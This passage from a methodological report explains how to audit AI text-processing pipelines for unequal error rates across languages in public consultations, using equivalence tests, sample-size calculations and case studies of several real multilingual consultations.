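| Language undetermined by software | 14 | 9 | 64% (39–84) | 6 | 2 | 1 | As above |

The 14 statements in the last row also appear in the rows above, under the language that each participant declared.

The English errors almost cancel out, but most of the Swahili ones favour the plan. A second table shows what this did to the result:

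| Language | For, as reported | Against, as reported | For, corrected | Against, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 826 | 345 | 840 | 360 |
| Spanish | 185 | 152 | 190 | 160 |
| Swahili | 62 | 55 | 62 | 70 |
| Tagalog | 15 | 24 | 15 | 28 |
| All | 1,088 | 576 | 1,107 | 618 |

Correction barely changes the overall majority. Among Swahili speakers, however, the pipeline reported a narrow majority for the plan, although most of those who took a side opposed it. An official who read only the overall result would have no reason to suspect the error.

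The ministry should also state how many statements each rate is based on. The pipeline dropped or mislabelled 15 of the 70 Swahili opponents (21%) but only 3 of the 62 supporters (5%), a difference that is not visible in the overall Swahili rate of 12%. Groups can be so small that their rates are very uncertain. In Subasi and Chudziak's audit of TikTok videos, the interval for the group with only 12 safe clips ran from 4.7% to 44.8%.

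Below the table, auditors should note how many people wrote the statements, whether reviewers read all of them or a random sample, and whether the intervals apply to this consultation or future ones. If a judge model did some of the grading, they should also report its exact version and instructions, its agreement with reviewers in each language, and the number of human grades used for the correction. If the audit measures stance strength, the table needs another column for opinions that became weaker or stronger.

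### Very small groups

Detailed tables can reveal what individuals said. If only three people in a district wrote in Tagalog and the table shows that all three opposed the plan, their neighbours may know who they are. Removing names doesn't prevent this, and neither does hiding a single number if readers can work it out. For example, anyone who has the total of 102 errors and the figures for the other three languages can calculate that Tagalog had four.

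One option is to set a minimum group size for reporting. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests US school students, publishes a group's average only if at least 62 students took part. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* notes that this keeps small groups out of policy discussions and makes disparities harder to identify. Under the same rule, the ministry would publish nothing about its 50 Tagalog speakers.

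Merging small languages into "other" can be just as misleading. Swahili and Tagalog together have 22 errors in 200 statements, or 11%. The merged rate would also be 11% if the pipeline had made errors on 9 of the 150 Swahili statements (6%) and 13 of the 50 Tagalog ones (26%). Readers couldn't tell these two cases apart from the merged rate, and the contractor wouldn't know which language to fix.

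Results from audit items written for the test don't have this problem, because they contain no participants' opinions. The ministry can publish them in full for every language, however few people speak it. For live statements in Tagalog, it could publish the number of errors and the interval but leave out how many people supported or opposed the plan. An independent auditor who has agreed to keep the data confidential could use the full table to check whether the errors changed the result for that group.

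## Deciding what counts as a pass

In the ministry's consultation, reviewers found 4 errors in 50 Tagalog statements and 56 in 1,400 English ones. The 95% confidence interval for the gap in error rates (Tagalog minus English) runs from about −1 to 15 percentage points, so the pipeline could be misreading Tagalog far more often than English. Yet the contractor could run a standard test on these numbers and truthfully report "no significant difference between languages", which many readers would take to mean that the pipeline treats the two languages equally.

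This mistake has a long history in medicine. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding. With 100 patients instead of the 1,800 that a calculation had suggested it needed, the trial had only a 5% chance of detecting the difference the researchers considered worthwhile. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

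If a pipeline passes whenever an audit finds no significant difference between languages, it is more likely to pass when the audit is small. A contractor who checks 20 Tagalog statements is less likely to find a significant gap than one who checks 500.

### Reversing the burden of proof

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the pipeline treats the languages unequally. No sample can show that a gap is exactly zero, so the auditor needs an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference between languages that the auditor has decided in advance to tolerate. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the test works like this:

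1. Assume that the Swahili error rate is at least 5 points higher than the English one, and test whether the data contradict this.
2. Assume that the Swahili error rate is at least 5 points lower, and test that too.
3. Declare the languages equivalent only if the data contradict both assumptions.

Statisticians call this procedure "two one-sided tests". If each test has a 5% error rate, the procedure amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −5 and +5 points. For error rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> in *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> items, the simplest version of that interval is:

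(*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>) ± 1.645 × √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) ÷ *n*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) ÷ *n*<sub>2</sub>)

Suppose the pipeline gets 20 of 400 English items wrong (5%) and 24 of 400 Swahili items wrong (6%). The gap is 1.0 percentage point, with an interval from −1.7 to 3.7. That whole interval is within the margin, so the two error rates count as equivalent.

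A non-inferiority test keeps only the first of the two assumptions. Flight and Julious (2016), in *Practical guide to sample size calculations*, explain how this differs from an equivalence test, using a study of nurses who take over work from doctors. An equivalence study has to show that the nurses are as good as the doctors and vice versa. A non-inferiority study has to show only that the nurses are as good as the doctors, so it also succeeds if they are better.

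If the ministry only wants to know that Swahili speakers aren't worse off than English speakers, a non-inferiority test is enough. If it wants to claim it treats both languages equally, it needs an equivalence test, because a pipeline can also favour the smaller language, as some judge models did when they scored Hindi above French.

### Pass, fail or cannot tell

The auditor compares the interval with the margin. The pipeline passes if the whole interval is within the margin and fails if it is all outside. If the interval crosses the margin, the result is inconclusive. The table shows the results of applying a 5-point non-inferiority margin to the ministry's live statements, then to a set of audit items. Its intervals come from a method that works better for small samples than the simple formula.

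| Comparison with English | Error rates | Gap (90% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, 400 statements | 6% and 4% | 2 points (0.1 to 4.4) | Pass |
| Swahili, 150 statements | 12% and 4% | 8 points (4.2 to 13.1) | Cannot tell |
| Tagalog, 50 statements | 8% and 4% | 4 points (−0.5 to 12.7) | Cannot tell |
| Swahili, 600 audit items in each language | 12% and 4% | 8 points (5.5 to 10.6) | Fail |

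Because reviewers read every live statement, the verdicts apply only to future consultations.

Swahili and Tagalog both get "cannot tell", but the only doubt about Swahili is whether its gap exceeds 5 points, whereas Tagalog may have no gap at all.

A gap can also be statistically significant and still pass. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, describes researchers who want to check that carrying heavy boxes doesn't affect people's mood, and who ignore differences of less than half a point on their scale. The average difference is 0.32 points. With 15 people in each group, the result is inconclusive. With 200 in each group and the same averages, the difference is significantly greater than zero but also significantly smaller than half a point, so by the researchers' standard it exists but is too small to matter.

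### How many items a pass takes

Suppose the true error rate is 5% in both languages, the margin is 5 points, and each one-sided test has a 5% error rate. The auditor wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing a pipeline that really does treat the languages equally. With the formula in Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*, equivalence needs this many independent items per language:

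*n* = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 326

The formula that Sealed Envelope gives for non-inferiority has a smaller second term, because chance can spoil the result in only one direction:

*n* = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 235

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Non-inferiority | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 235 | 326 |
| 2.5% error rate for each test | 299 | 400 |
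| True error rates of 5% in English and 7% in Swahili | 774 | 774 |
| Margin of 2 points | 1,469 | 2,034 |

Clinical trials usually use the stricter 2.5%. The third row shows why an auditor shouldn't assume that the languages are exactly equal just to keep the audit small. If the true gap is 2 points, it is only 3 points from the margin, and a non-inferiority test needs more than three times as many items as it would if there were no gap.

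The 150 live Swahili statements are too few for an equivalence test. If reviewers compared them with 150 English ones, a pipeline that treats the two languages equally would have only a 27% chance of passing, or 63% in a non-inferiority test. Reviewing all 1,400 English statements would raise these chances to about 69% and 85%. The 85% would be enough for a non-inferiority test, but the calculation assumes that each statement comes from a different person and that the true gap is zero. Swahili and English speakers may also have written about different things.

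Audit items avoid these problems because the ministry can write as many as it needs and express the same opinions in both languages. At 15 minutes each, 326 Swahili items would take about 82 hours.

Parallel items can also reduce the number needed. They resemble the matched pairs in a stroke study described by Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values*. Neurologists assess each patient twice on the same day, once by video and once in person, to test whether video is non-inferior. With matched pairs, the uncertainty depends on the cases where only one of the two assessments is correct:

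variance of the gap = (share wrong only in Swahili + share wrong only in English − gap²) ÷ *n*

If the pipeline tends to fail on the same opinions in both languages, fewer pairs disagree. Suppose it fails on 3% of them in both languages, 2% only in Swahili and 2% only in English. The error rate in each language is still 5%, but roughly 100 pairs are enough for non-inferiority and 140 for equivalence.

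In the earlier example with 200 pairs, 22 were correct only in English and 4 only in Swahili. The gap is 9 points, with a 90% interval of 4.9 to 13.1, so the verdict is still "cannot tell", though only just. Treating the two languages as unrelated samples would have widened the interval to between 2.7 and 15.3.

### An audit too weak to find a difference

Careless work can help a drug pass an equivalence test by hiding a real difference between treatments, whereas in a trial meant to show that a new drug works better, it usually counts against the researchers because it hides the benefit. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) therefore calls for evidence of assay sensitivity, a trial's ability to detect a difference if there is one.

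A language audit lacks this ability if its items are too easy or its grader misses most Swahili errors.

To test the audit's sensitivity, the auditor could also run the Swahili items through a deliberately weakened pipeline, such as one with an old translator known to be poor. If that pipeline also passes, the audit can't distinguish good pipelines from bad ones. A placebo group can test a drug trial's sensitivity in a similar way.

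The agency also warns against methods of handling missing data that make two treatments look more alike than they are. This is another reason to count dropped statements as errors.

### Borrowed pass marks

#### The four-fifths rule

US regulators have long used a rule of thumb for hiring. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, they treat this as a sign of discrimination. A contractor might apply the same ratio to accuracy. If the pipeline handles 95% of English statements correctly and 76% of Swahili ones, the ratio is:

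76 ÷ 95 = 0.80

The pipeline passes, although it gets 5% of English statements wrong and 24% of Swahili ones, almost five times the English rate. Applying the ratio to error rates instead would be too strict, because a pipeline with error rates of 1.0% and 1.3% would fail.

The four-fifths rule makes more sense for hiring, where employers often select only a small share of applicants. If they hire 10% of one group, the other group's rate can't fall below 8%. When rates are close to 100%, as accuracy often is, the rule allows a gap of nearly 20 percentage points. The rule may also be losing its official status. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the US employment regulator is close to withdrawing decades-old hiring guidelines, apparently the ones that contain the rule.

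#### A 5-point gap that is also significant

In their audit of TikTok videos, Subasi and Chudziak counted a gap between language groups as real only if it was at least 5 percentage points and statistically significant. Requiring both protects a developer from accusations based on trivial or random differences, so it is a reasonable standard for a "fail".

The lack of a significant gap is a poor standard for a pass because the test can rarely detect a gap when a group is small. In Subasi and Chudziak's study, the smallest group had so few safe clips that the test would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the system had wrongly flagged 45–50% of them. They warn against treating the lack of a significant gap as evidence of fairness.

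#### 80% agreement with people

In a study of emotional conversations with Claude, Anthropic's researchers revised their definitions and prompts until Claude's labels agreed with human ones more than 80% of the time. Three people then labelled 100 new conversations as a final check, according to the *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025). Agreement was 93.9% on whether a conversation was mainly about creating content, 89.8% on whether Claude had pushed back and 84.3% on the type of conversation.

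Checking the final version on fresh conversations was good practice, but 100 is a small sample. The 95% interval for the lowest figure is roughly 76% to 90%, so the true rate could be below the pass mark.

The validation results aren't broken down by language. That may not matter for a study of overall patterns, but an audit of equal treatment couldn't use an overall figure as its criterion, because that figure can be high even when the pipeline handles one language badly.

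The difficulty of the task matters too. The same study's sentiment classifier scored 92.4% on film reviews with two possible labels and 67.6% on tweets with three. With a pass mark of 80%, it would pass on the reviews and fail on the tweets, even though the best published result on the tweets was only 73.4%.

### Floors, gaps and outcomes

A pass mark can apply to each language separately, to the difference between languages or to the result of the consultation. Suppose the ministry is choosing between two pipelines and considers a floor (no more than 10% errors in any language) and a gap criterion (no more than 5 points above the best language):

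| | English errors | Swahili errors | Floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline A | 2% | 9% | Pass | Fail (7 points) |
| Pipeline B | 14% | 16% | Fail | Pass (2 points) |

Pipeline A is better for both groups, but a ministry that looked only at the gap would choose B. Some of the worst models in the European Parliament study could have passed a gap test in the same way.

A floor alone would allow error rates of 1% in English and 10% in Swahili. However, it takes less work to test because it needs no English items. If the true error rate in Swahili is 5%, roughly 180 items give an 80% chance of showing that it is below 10%.

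Another option is to judge each pipeline by its worst-served language, which favours A (9% against 16%). This helps compare pipelines, but it doesn't show whether the better one is good enough.

Judging the pipeline only by whether its errors changed the final result would almost never protect the 50 Tagalog speakers, because the pipeline could misread all of them without changing the overall majority. An official may care only about the final result, and in the ministry's consultation the errors didn't change it. Correcting them still left a clear majority for the plan.

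A few errors can also change the outcome. Suppose that, of 2,000 statements, 205 say that doctors should keep the final decision and 204 are about waiting times. If the pipeline files four of the statements about doctors under another theme, waiting times move into first place, even though four errors in 2,000 would satisfy any reasonable floor or gap criterion.

Whether an error changes the outcome depends on how close the result is, which nobody knows in advance. A floor and a gap criterion are therefore better for deciding whether to use a pipeline. The outcome check is better for deciding what to publish from a given consultation, and the ministry should run it for each language as well as overall. In this case, the check for each language would have shown that the pipeline had reversed the majority among Swahili speakers.

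If the auditor uses flip rates instead of error rates, the margin should apply to the excess over the noise floor.

Each added language also makes it harder for a pipeline to pass overall. If the Spanish, Swahili and Tagalog comparisons each have 80% power, a pipeline that treats the languages equally passes all three only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%, treating the comparisons as independent). Using about 370 items per language instead of 235 would restore the chance of passing all three non-inferiority tests to 80%. The risk of a false failure also grows with each language if failing in one fails the whole pipeline. For this reason, Subasi and Chudziak adjusted their tests for the number of comparisons.

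### Whether identical treatment is the right aim

Some researchers think that language models should give different answers in different languages. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States to choose whether answers to medical questions should rest on current science regardless of the question's language, or reflect the medical approaches of the culture associated with that language.

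| Profession | Respondents | Preferred consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Language technology researchers | 121 | 61.2% |
| Medical professionals | 170 | 53.7% |
| Anthropologists | 57 | 19.2% |

Medical professionals also differed by country. In the United States 57% preferred adaptation, compared with 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany.

Both sides have good arguments. Bui and colleagues cite research in which a model gave poorer answers in Hindi than in English, which could have put patients at risk. They also describe a chatbot for women in India that lost marks because its dietary advice didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States. The survey can't show which differences respondents would accept, because it offered only two options and didn't separate the content of an answer from how it is expressed. The three countries surveyed are also all wealthy and Western.

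Processing a statement is a different task from answering a question. The right answer to a question about cancer screening may depend on where the person lives, because national guidelines differ. But when a participant writes that they oppose the ministry's plan, they have already decided what the statement means, and the pipeline only has to report it. A pipeline that softened Swahili objections to suit some idea of Swahili culture would misreport what participants said.

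The aim is to produce the same result for the same meaning, which may require the pipeline to process languages differently. For example, it may need a different translator for Swahili, or instructions about indirect refusals that are unnecessary for English.

Adaptation also matters for the list of themes. Bui and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 80% of people in Africa rely on traditional herbal medicine for primary care. Suppose several Swahili speakers ask that clinics cooperate with traditional healers, but the ministry drew up its themes from English comments and has none that fits. The pipeline would file these statements under "other". It would file their English translations there too, so the flip rate would be zero and a parallel test would not reveal the problem. Speakers of each language should therefore check the list of themes before the audit begins.

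### Who sets the margin, and when

Statistics can't determine how much inequality is acceptable. Flight and Julious call the choice of a non-inferiority limit controversial even in medicine, where regulators publish guidance on it. The European Medicines Agency recommends consulting experts or patient representatives, especially where evidence is sparse. The ministry should similarly involve people who speak the affected languages, along with the officials who will use the results. The contractor can explain what is technically feasible but shouldn't set the limit, because a looser limit makes its product more likely to pass.

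A language model can't stand in for these people. Bui and colleagues gave their survey question to 11 models and told them to answer as members of each profession. When answering as medical professionals, the models chose consistency 83.6% of the time, compared with 53.7% for real medical professionals. The models also didn't reproduce the differences between countries.

Representatives may find a margin easier to discuss as a number of people. Five percentage points means seven or eight extra misread statements among 150 Swahili speakers, but 500 among 10,000. The ministry could also show representatives reports with different numbers of planted errors and ask how many errors would make them stop trusting a report.

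Everyone should agree on the margin before seeing any results. The interval for the ministry's live Swahili statements runs from 4.2 to 13.1 points, so a contractor who proposed a 15-point margin afterwards could change the result from "cannot tell" to "pass". The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages changing a margin after the fact, because it is then hard to show that the data didn't influence the choice. The ministry should publish its margin, its definition of an error and its plan for a failed test before the audit starts.

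The agency also rejects two arguments that contractors are likely to make. The first is that a strict margin would require too large a study. The agency thinks researchers who can't run a big enough study should say they can't demonstrate equivalence, instead of picking a margin they can meet. The ministry may have to say so for live Tagalog statements. The second argument is that a treatment's expected advantages in other areas, such as convenience, justify a wider margin. Likewise, the ministry shouldn't accept a larger gap because the pipeline is fast or cheap.

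### After a failure

If the pipeline fails for one language, the ministry can have people process that language's statements instead. This is easy when there are few statements. At five minutes per statement, two readers would need a total of 25 hours to each label all 150 Swahili statements. For 15,000 statements they would need 2,500 hours, so the ministry would probably have to repair the faulty stage and rerun the pipeline.

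Until then, it can leave the language out of the combined ranking and report it separately, with the rate and direction of its errors. Separate reporting alerts readers to the problem but excludes Swahili speakers from the ranking that officials are most likely to use, so it should be temporary.

The ministry can also publish its results without claiming that it treated all languages equally, and it should do at least this after a verdict of "cannot tell". It could write, for example, "We found no large difference for Tagalog, but we checked too few statements to rule one out." It can then commission more audit items. Since there are only 50 Tagalog statements, it can have people read them all in the meantime.

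A pass isn't enough on its own. The European Medicines Agency weighs a trial's quality and its other results before approving a drug, even if the drug has met the margin. Similarly, a pipeline could meet a 5-point margin while nearly all its Swahili errors favoured the ministry's plan, and the ministry would still have to correct the count.

After a repair, the auditor should test the pipeline with new items, because the contractor may have tuned it to the old ones. Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. If the true gap is exactly at the margin, each non-inferiority test has a 5% chance of passing the pipeline by mistake, and the chance of at least one mistaken pass in three independent attempts is about 14%. The ministry should limit the number of attempts in advance and publish the result of each one.

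## What multilingual consultations have checked in practice

Organisers of multilingual consultations have mostly asked speakers of each language to review the wording. They have published little about how often their pipelines misread a statement. The main public accounts of the four consultations compared in the table at the end of this section give no error rate for any language.

### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

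The most thoroughly checked of the four consultations ran from April to July 2024, during a war. The Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of peacebuilding organisations, brought together more than 100 peacebuilders to look for common ground. Konya and colleagues, who ran the process with the Alliance, treated the participants as three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Each group first held its own dialogue, in Hebrew or Palestinian Arabic. About 120 people then joined a shared dialogue in Hebrew, Palestinian Arabic and English.

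In each round, participants typed anonymous answers on an online platform called Remesh and voted on a sample of each other's answers. Software picked out the statements with support across the relevant groups, and a GPT-4 model condensed these into a short list. Language experts compared the list with the original statements, and participants then voted on the result.

The model's instructions had worked well in English, but the team didn't know whether to translate them for Hebrew and Arabic statements. Native speakers translated the instructions and the example outputs, and the team ran versions of the pipeline with different mixtures of English and translated text. Without knowing which version had produced each list, native speakers then chose the list that best reflected the content, culture and language of the original statements. In every comparison, they preferred the version with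 instructions and examples in their own language.

That seems to conflict with the tests by Zhan and colleagues, in which changing the language of the instructions moved success rates by only 1.8 points. But those tests counted correct answers to well-defined tasks, while the native speakers here judged how well a text captured what people had said. The GPT-4 models were also older. The paper doesn't report how many reviewers or comparisons there were, so "every comparison" may mean only a handful. A version that reviewers prefer can also still leave out some ideas.

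The team used the translated instructions for the separate dialogues. It ran similar comparisons for the joint dialogue but doesn't report which version reviewers preferred. The joint instructions printed in the paper are in English and call for each statement in all three languages.

#### Live translation and the ranking

For the joint dialogue, the team wrote the questions in English, translated them with Google Translate and had native speakers correct them. Google Translate also translated each participant's statements into the other two languages within moments, but nobody reviewed those translations before people voted on them. The team told participants about this and asked them to write clearly and concisely. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that the translations may have lost some of the intended meaning.

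Translation quality matters more here than in an ordinary poll because the process ranked statements by max-min agreement, the level of support in the least supportive group. Suppose 90% of people on each of two sides would agree with a Hebrew statement if it were translated well. If the Arabic version is so clumsy that a fifth of its Palestinian supporters no longer agree, support on that side, and therefore max-min agreement, drops to 72%, while the average of the two sides drops only to 81%.

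The team also used the formula behind Community Notes, the corrections that users of the social network X write for each other's posts:

predicted vote ≈ *μ* + *i<sub>p</sub>* + *i<sub>s</sub>* + *f<sub>p</sub>* × *f<sub>s</sub>*

Here *μ* is how readily people agree in general, *i<sub>p</sub>* is how readily person *p* agrees with anything, and *i<sub>s</sub>* is how much support statement *s* gets regardless of side. The last term measures how well the person's position on the main line of disagreement (*f<sub>p</sub>*) matches the statement's slant (*f<sub>s</sub>*). The team looked for statements with a high *i<sub>s</sub>* and a slant near zero. If Hebrew speakers accept a statement and Arabic speakers reject a garbled translation, the formula gives the statement a slant its writer never intended.

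A statement needed to pass only one of the two tests, which protected some statements from exclusion. But a bad translation could make a statement fail both, and nobody measured how often this happened.

#### Review of the final statements

The later stages had much stronger safeguards. Native speakers checked the final statements in all three languages against the originals and against each other. Representatives of both sides jointly reviewed the questions, the final statements and the results.

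In the separate dialogues, Israeli participants said they would not accept "justification" of the attack of October 7, 2023. When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders discussed this, some worried that it would also rule out explaining why the attack happened. The group agreed that justifying the attack meant claiming it was morally right, while explaining it meant analysing its causes. A translation that used one word for both would have undone that agreement.

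#### What the closing vote could show

The final vote did not involve a model. Participants rated the statements on a five-point scale and ranked them. All five demands addressed to world leaders won at least 90% agreement in every group, and an immediate ceasefire with the release of all hostages ranked first. Five messages to people in the region won at least 84%, with the lowest agreement for a call to demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion.

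These results are good evidence that participants accepted the final statements, but they can't show what the pipeline dropped earlier. Suppose the live dialogue produced 20 ideas with broad support, and the pipeline lost five of them, all written in Arabic. If the other 15 were popular, the vote would look the same as if nothing were missing.

The vote also can't show that everyone agreed to the same thing, because people could read the statements in their own language. If the Arabic text called for an "end" to hostilities and the Hebrew text for a "pause", both could win 90% of the vote. Only the reviewers comparing the three versions would catch the difference.

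High agreement can be a warning sign. Konya and colleagues note that people agree more easily on bland or abstract statements than on specific ones, so a process that selects for agreement may favour bland ones. A pipeline that weakened firm demands could therefore get more agreement in the final vote than one that preserved them.

The organisers could check for lost statements by using their existing records to count how many statements people wrote in each language and how many of those the ranking selected. If the ranking selected 30 of 300 Hebrew statements and 15 of 300 Arabic ones, the difference might reflect opinion, translation or both. A professional translator could then retranslate some of the rejected Arabic statements, and a few Hebrew speakers could vote on both versions. If the new translations won clearly more support, poor translation would be part of the cause.

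Outsiders can't do this with the published results, because the team withheld all figures for individual sides and released only measures that give each side equal weight. It did so to prevent misuse that might inflame the conflict. That is a reasonable precaution, but the team could still have published translation error rates, which don't reveal anyone's opinions. The team describes the work as a case study carried out under time pressure, with little room for controlled experiments.

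The same platform, Remesh, has a longer history in peacebuilding. According to Konya and colleagues, the United Nations has used it for more than 60 dialogues in countries including Libya, Yemen, Iraq, Haiti and Bolivia. Their paper doesn't describe what language checks those dialogues used.

### Anthropic's 81,000 interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview about their hopes and fears for AI. The final dataset contains 80,508 people in 159 countries, who used 70 languages. Claude did most of the work that involved language. It asked a fixed set of questions and wrote its own follow-ups, then sorted the answers into categories, rated each person's overall attitude to AI and picked out quotations.

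*Compacting*, an essay about Anthropic's study, compares the study with the World Bank's *Voices of the Poor*, for which almost 400 people spent about two years interviewing 60,000 people in 23 countries. The World Bank's teams included local researchers who could notice when an answer didn't fit the notes. A small team carried out Anthropic's study in about three months, so most answers were probably never read by a person who knew the language.

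#### What people checked

Researchers manually reviewed the quotations chosen for publication to remove identifying details. This review didn't test whether the translations or labels were correct.

*Compacting* quotes the study's appendix as calling the classifiers "hand-validated", which suggests that people compared at least some of Claude's labels with their own judgement. It isn't clear from the phrase how many interviews they read, in which languages, or how often they disagreed with Claude, and the main report has no figures on this either.

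*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), which compares chatbot use across languages and countries' income levels, includes a more informative check. Two researchers labelled conversations without seeing the model's labels. The model's labels agreed with their consensus at a kappa of 0.743, and the model agreed with one of the researchers more often than the two agreed with each other. The study presents this as a sign that the disagreements come from ambiguous conversations rather than systematic error. That may be true overall, but a single kappa for all conversations can't rule out systematic error in one of the smaller languages.

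*Compacting* reports that Anthropic interviewed 112,846 people and discarded about 32,000 interviews (29%) as "spammy, unserious, or extremely minimal". A filter for minimal answers could remove more people who write briefly, or who write in a language in which Claude asks less engaging questions. Of the remaining respondents, 97.6% gave substantive answers about their hopes and 88.1% about their concerns, according to *What do you want from AI?*, another essay on the study. Breaking down these figures and the discard rate by language would need no extra human labelling.

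The follow-up questions could also affect the categories. Anthropic found that many people first talked about productivity and mentioned a deeper goal, such as time with their family, only when the interviewer asked what productivity would give them. If Claude asked weaker follow-ups in Amharic than in English, more Amharic speakers would end up in the professional goals category. *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions* (Cotter, De and Kumar, 2026) criticises Anthropic for not specifying the prompts behind these follow-ups. Publishing the prompts would help an auditor compare the interviewer's behaviour across languages.

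#### Why the regional comparisons depend on language

Anthropic reports clear differences between regions. For example, 18% of respondents in North America worried about how governments and institutions will oversee AI, compared with 12% in East Asia. The comparison assumes that Claude detects this worry equally well in English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese.

Suppose that the true share is 20% in both regions. If Claude notices the worry in 90% of the North American interviews that contain it and in 60% of the East Asian ones, the results are:

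North America: 20% × 0.90 = 18%  East Asia: 20% × 0.60 = 12%

This would reproduce the published gap even if opinions did not differ. The example is probably too pessimistic, because East Asian respondents raised other concerns more often than the global average, such as losing the ability to think for oneself (18% against 16%). A classifier that missed 40% of every kind of worry East Asians expressed would have lowered those figures too. To produce this pattern, it would have to be especially poor at detecting governance worries or file some of them under other headings.

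The ratings of overall attitude are more sensitive to small scoring differences because Anthropic counted an interview as positive if it scored at least 5 on a seven-point scale. A small shift in how Claude reads a language could move many interviews across that line. If 20% of interviews in a language deserve a 5 and Claude gives a quarter of them a 4, the share of positive interviews falls by 5 percentage points. Such a shift is plausible, since judge models have scored the same content up to half a point apart on a five-point scale in different languages. The largest gap between regions is about 11 points, with 35.6% of interviews from Western Europe falling short of a positive rating, compared with 24.2% from Sub-Saharan Africa.

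Anthropic suggests several reasons why people in poorer countries seem more optimistic, including that Claude users there may be especially keen on new technology and that AI has not yet changed much of their daily work. It does not list unequal classification across languages among them. The company also found that worry about jobs was the best predictor of a person's attitude to AI, and that both vary by region in the same way. This is not independent support for the regional difference in optimism, because Claude produced both ratings from the same interviews. If Claude tends to miss polite or indirect criticism in a language, speakers of that language will seem both less worried and more positive.

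Other evidence suggests that much of the regional pattern is real. Many respondents in Nigeria, India and Uganda probably answered in English, the language with the most text in Claude's training data. Tests of Clio also found only small differences between languages when it sorted by broad topic. Most regions have thousands of respondents, so chance explains little of the pattern. The exception is Central Asia, where the sample rounds to zero thousand in Anthropic's chart. Even with 500 respondents, the 14% there who mainly wanted AI for learning would have a margin of error of about 3 points.

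Anthropic could separate the effect of language from that of region fairly easily by first comparing English interviews from Nigeria, India and the United States. If the Nigerians and Indians were still more positive, a difference between languages couldn't explain it, though dialect might play a part. Anthropic could also compare French and English interviews from Canada, where both groups live under the same national government.

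The most direct check would be to have native speakers label a random sample of interviews without seeing Claude's answers. With 150 interviews in each of ten languages, an agreement rate near 85% would be accurate to within about 6 points in each language. Two readers per interview, at ten minutes each, would take 500 hours in total, which is modest for a study of this size.

#### A second analysis of the same interviews

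Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) used the interviews to study work. Claude inferred people's occupations from passing remarks and looked for passages suggesting that their own jobs were at risk. The analysis warns that these inferences could be wrong, since respondents were not asked directly about many of these things.

Missing information is a risk as well as wrong information. Claude could infer a career stage for only about half of the respondents, and 42% gave no clear indication of whether AI had made them more productive. If Claude picks up passing remarks less reliably in Vietnamese than in English, Vietnamese speakers will be more likely to be left out of the results. Publishing the share of respondents with an inferred occupation in each language would help reveal this, although the share could also be lower in some languages because people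 mention their jobs less often in some cultures.

### A citizens' assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette

Participants did more of the checking in Esch-sur-Alzette, a city of 38,000 people in Luxembourg. In March 2026, the city convened an assembly of 40 randomly selected residents to discuss its future, including public spaces and support for vulnerable people. DemocracyNext's *Lessons from Esch-sur-Alzette's first tech-supported, multilingual citizens' assembly* (2026) describes discussions in French, English and Luxembourgish, where some members relied on a neighbour to interpret into Turkish or Arabic. Human interpreters translated the plenary presentations.

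At each table, a phone ran a platform called Dembrane, which transcribed and analyzed the conversation. At the end of each discussion, while they still remembered what they had said, members and facilitators read the analysis together and corrected errors in the software's interpretation. Unlike the peacebuilders' final vote, this check could reveal omissions, because people who noticed that their point was missing could add it.

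The check covered the analysis of each table's conversation. Dembrane could then translate that analysis for the other tables, and one facilitator who didn't speak French followed the French groups through English translations. DemocracyNext doesn't mention anyone checking those translations, so a French-speaking table could approve an accurate analysis while the rest of the assembly read a distorted translation of it.

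The facilitators had planned to mix languages at each table, but constant interpreting slowed the conversation and made some people hesitant to speak. After the first session, they grouped people by language. This probably made transcription easier, since each phone recorded mostly one language, but a poor transcript could now affect the record of most of what one language group had said.

Some contributions went through a human interpreter before they reached the software. For example, a Turkish-speaking member sat with the French groups while her husband interpreted. If he shortened her remarks, the transcript would contain only the shorter French version, and an auditor comparing the transcript with the analysis would not detect the omission.

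DemocracyNext published no error figures, and it wrote its account while the assembly was still under way. The account isn't an independent evaluation, because DemocracyNext helped to design the assembly and Dembrane's co-founder monitored the software during the sessions. If Dembrane saved the text before and after members corrected it, an independent auditor could count the corrections in each language and separate small slips from changed positions. The auditor could start with Luxembourgish, because models have far less text to learn from in Luxembourgish than in French. A higher count might only mean that some tables checked their text more thoroughly.

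### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project designed *Global Dialogues*, a series of consultations about AI. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, supplies the participants and their demographic data. Participants spend 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh answering questions and responding to each other's views. Companies, governments and other organisations can add their own questions.

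The project's description doesn't specify which languages participants use, how their statements are translated or whether anyone checks the translations. These details matter because the organisation's first pilot covered eight languages.

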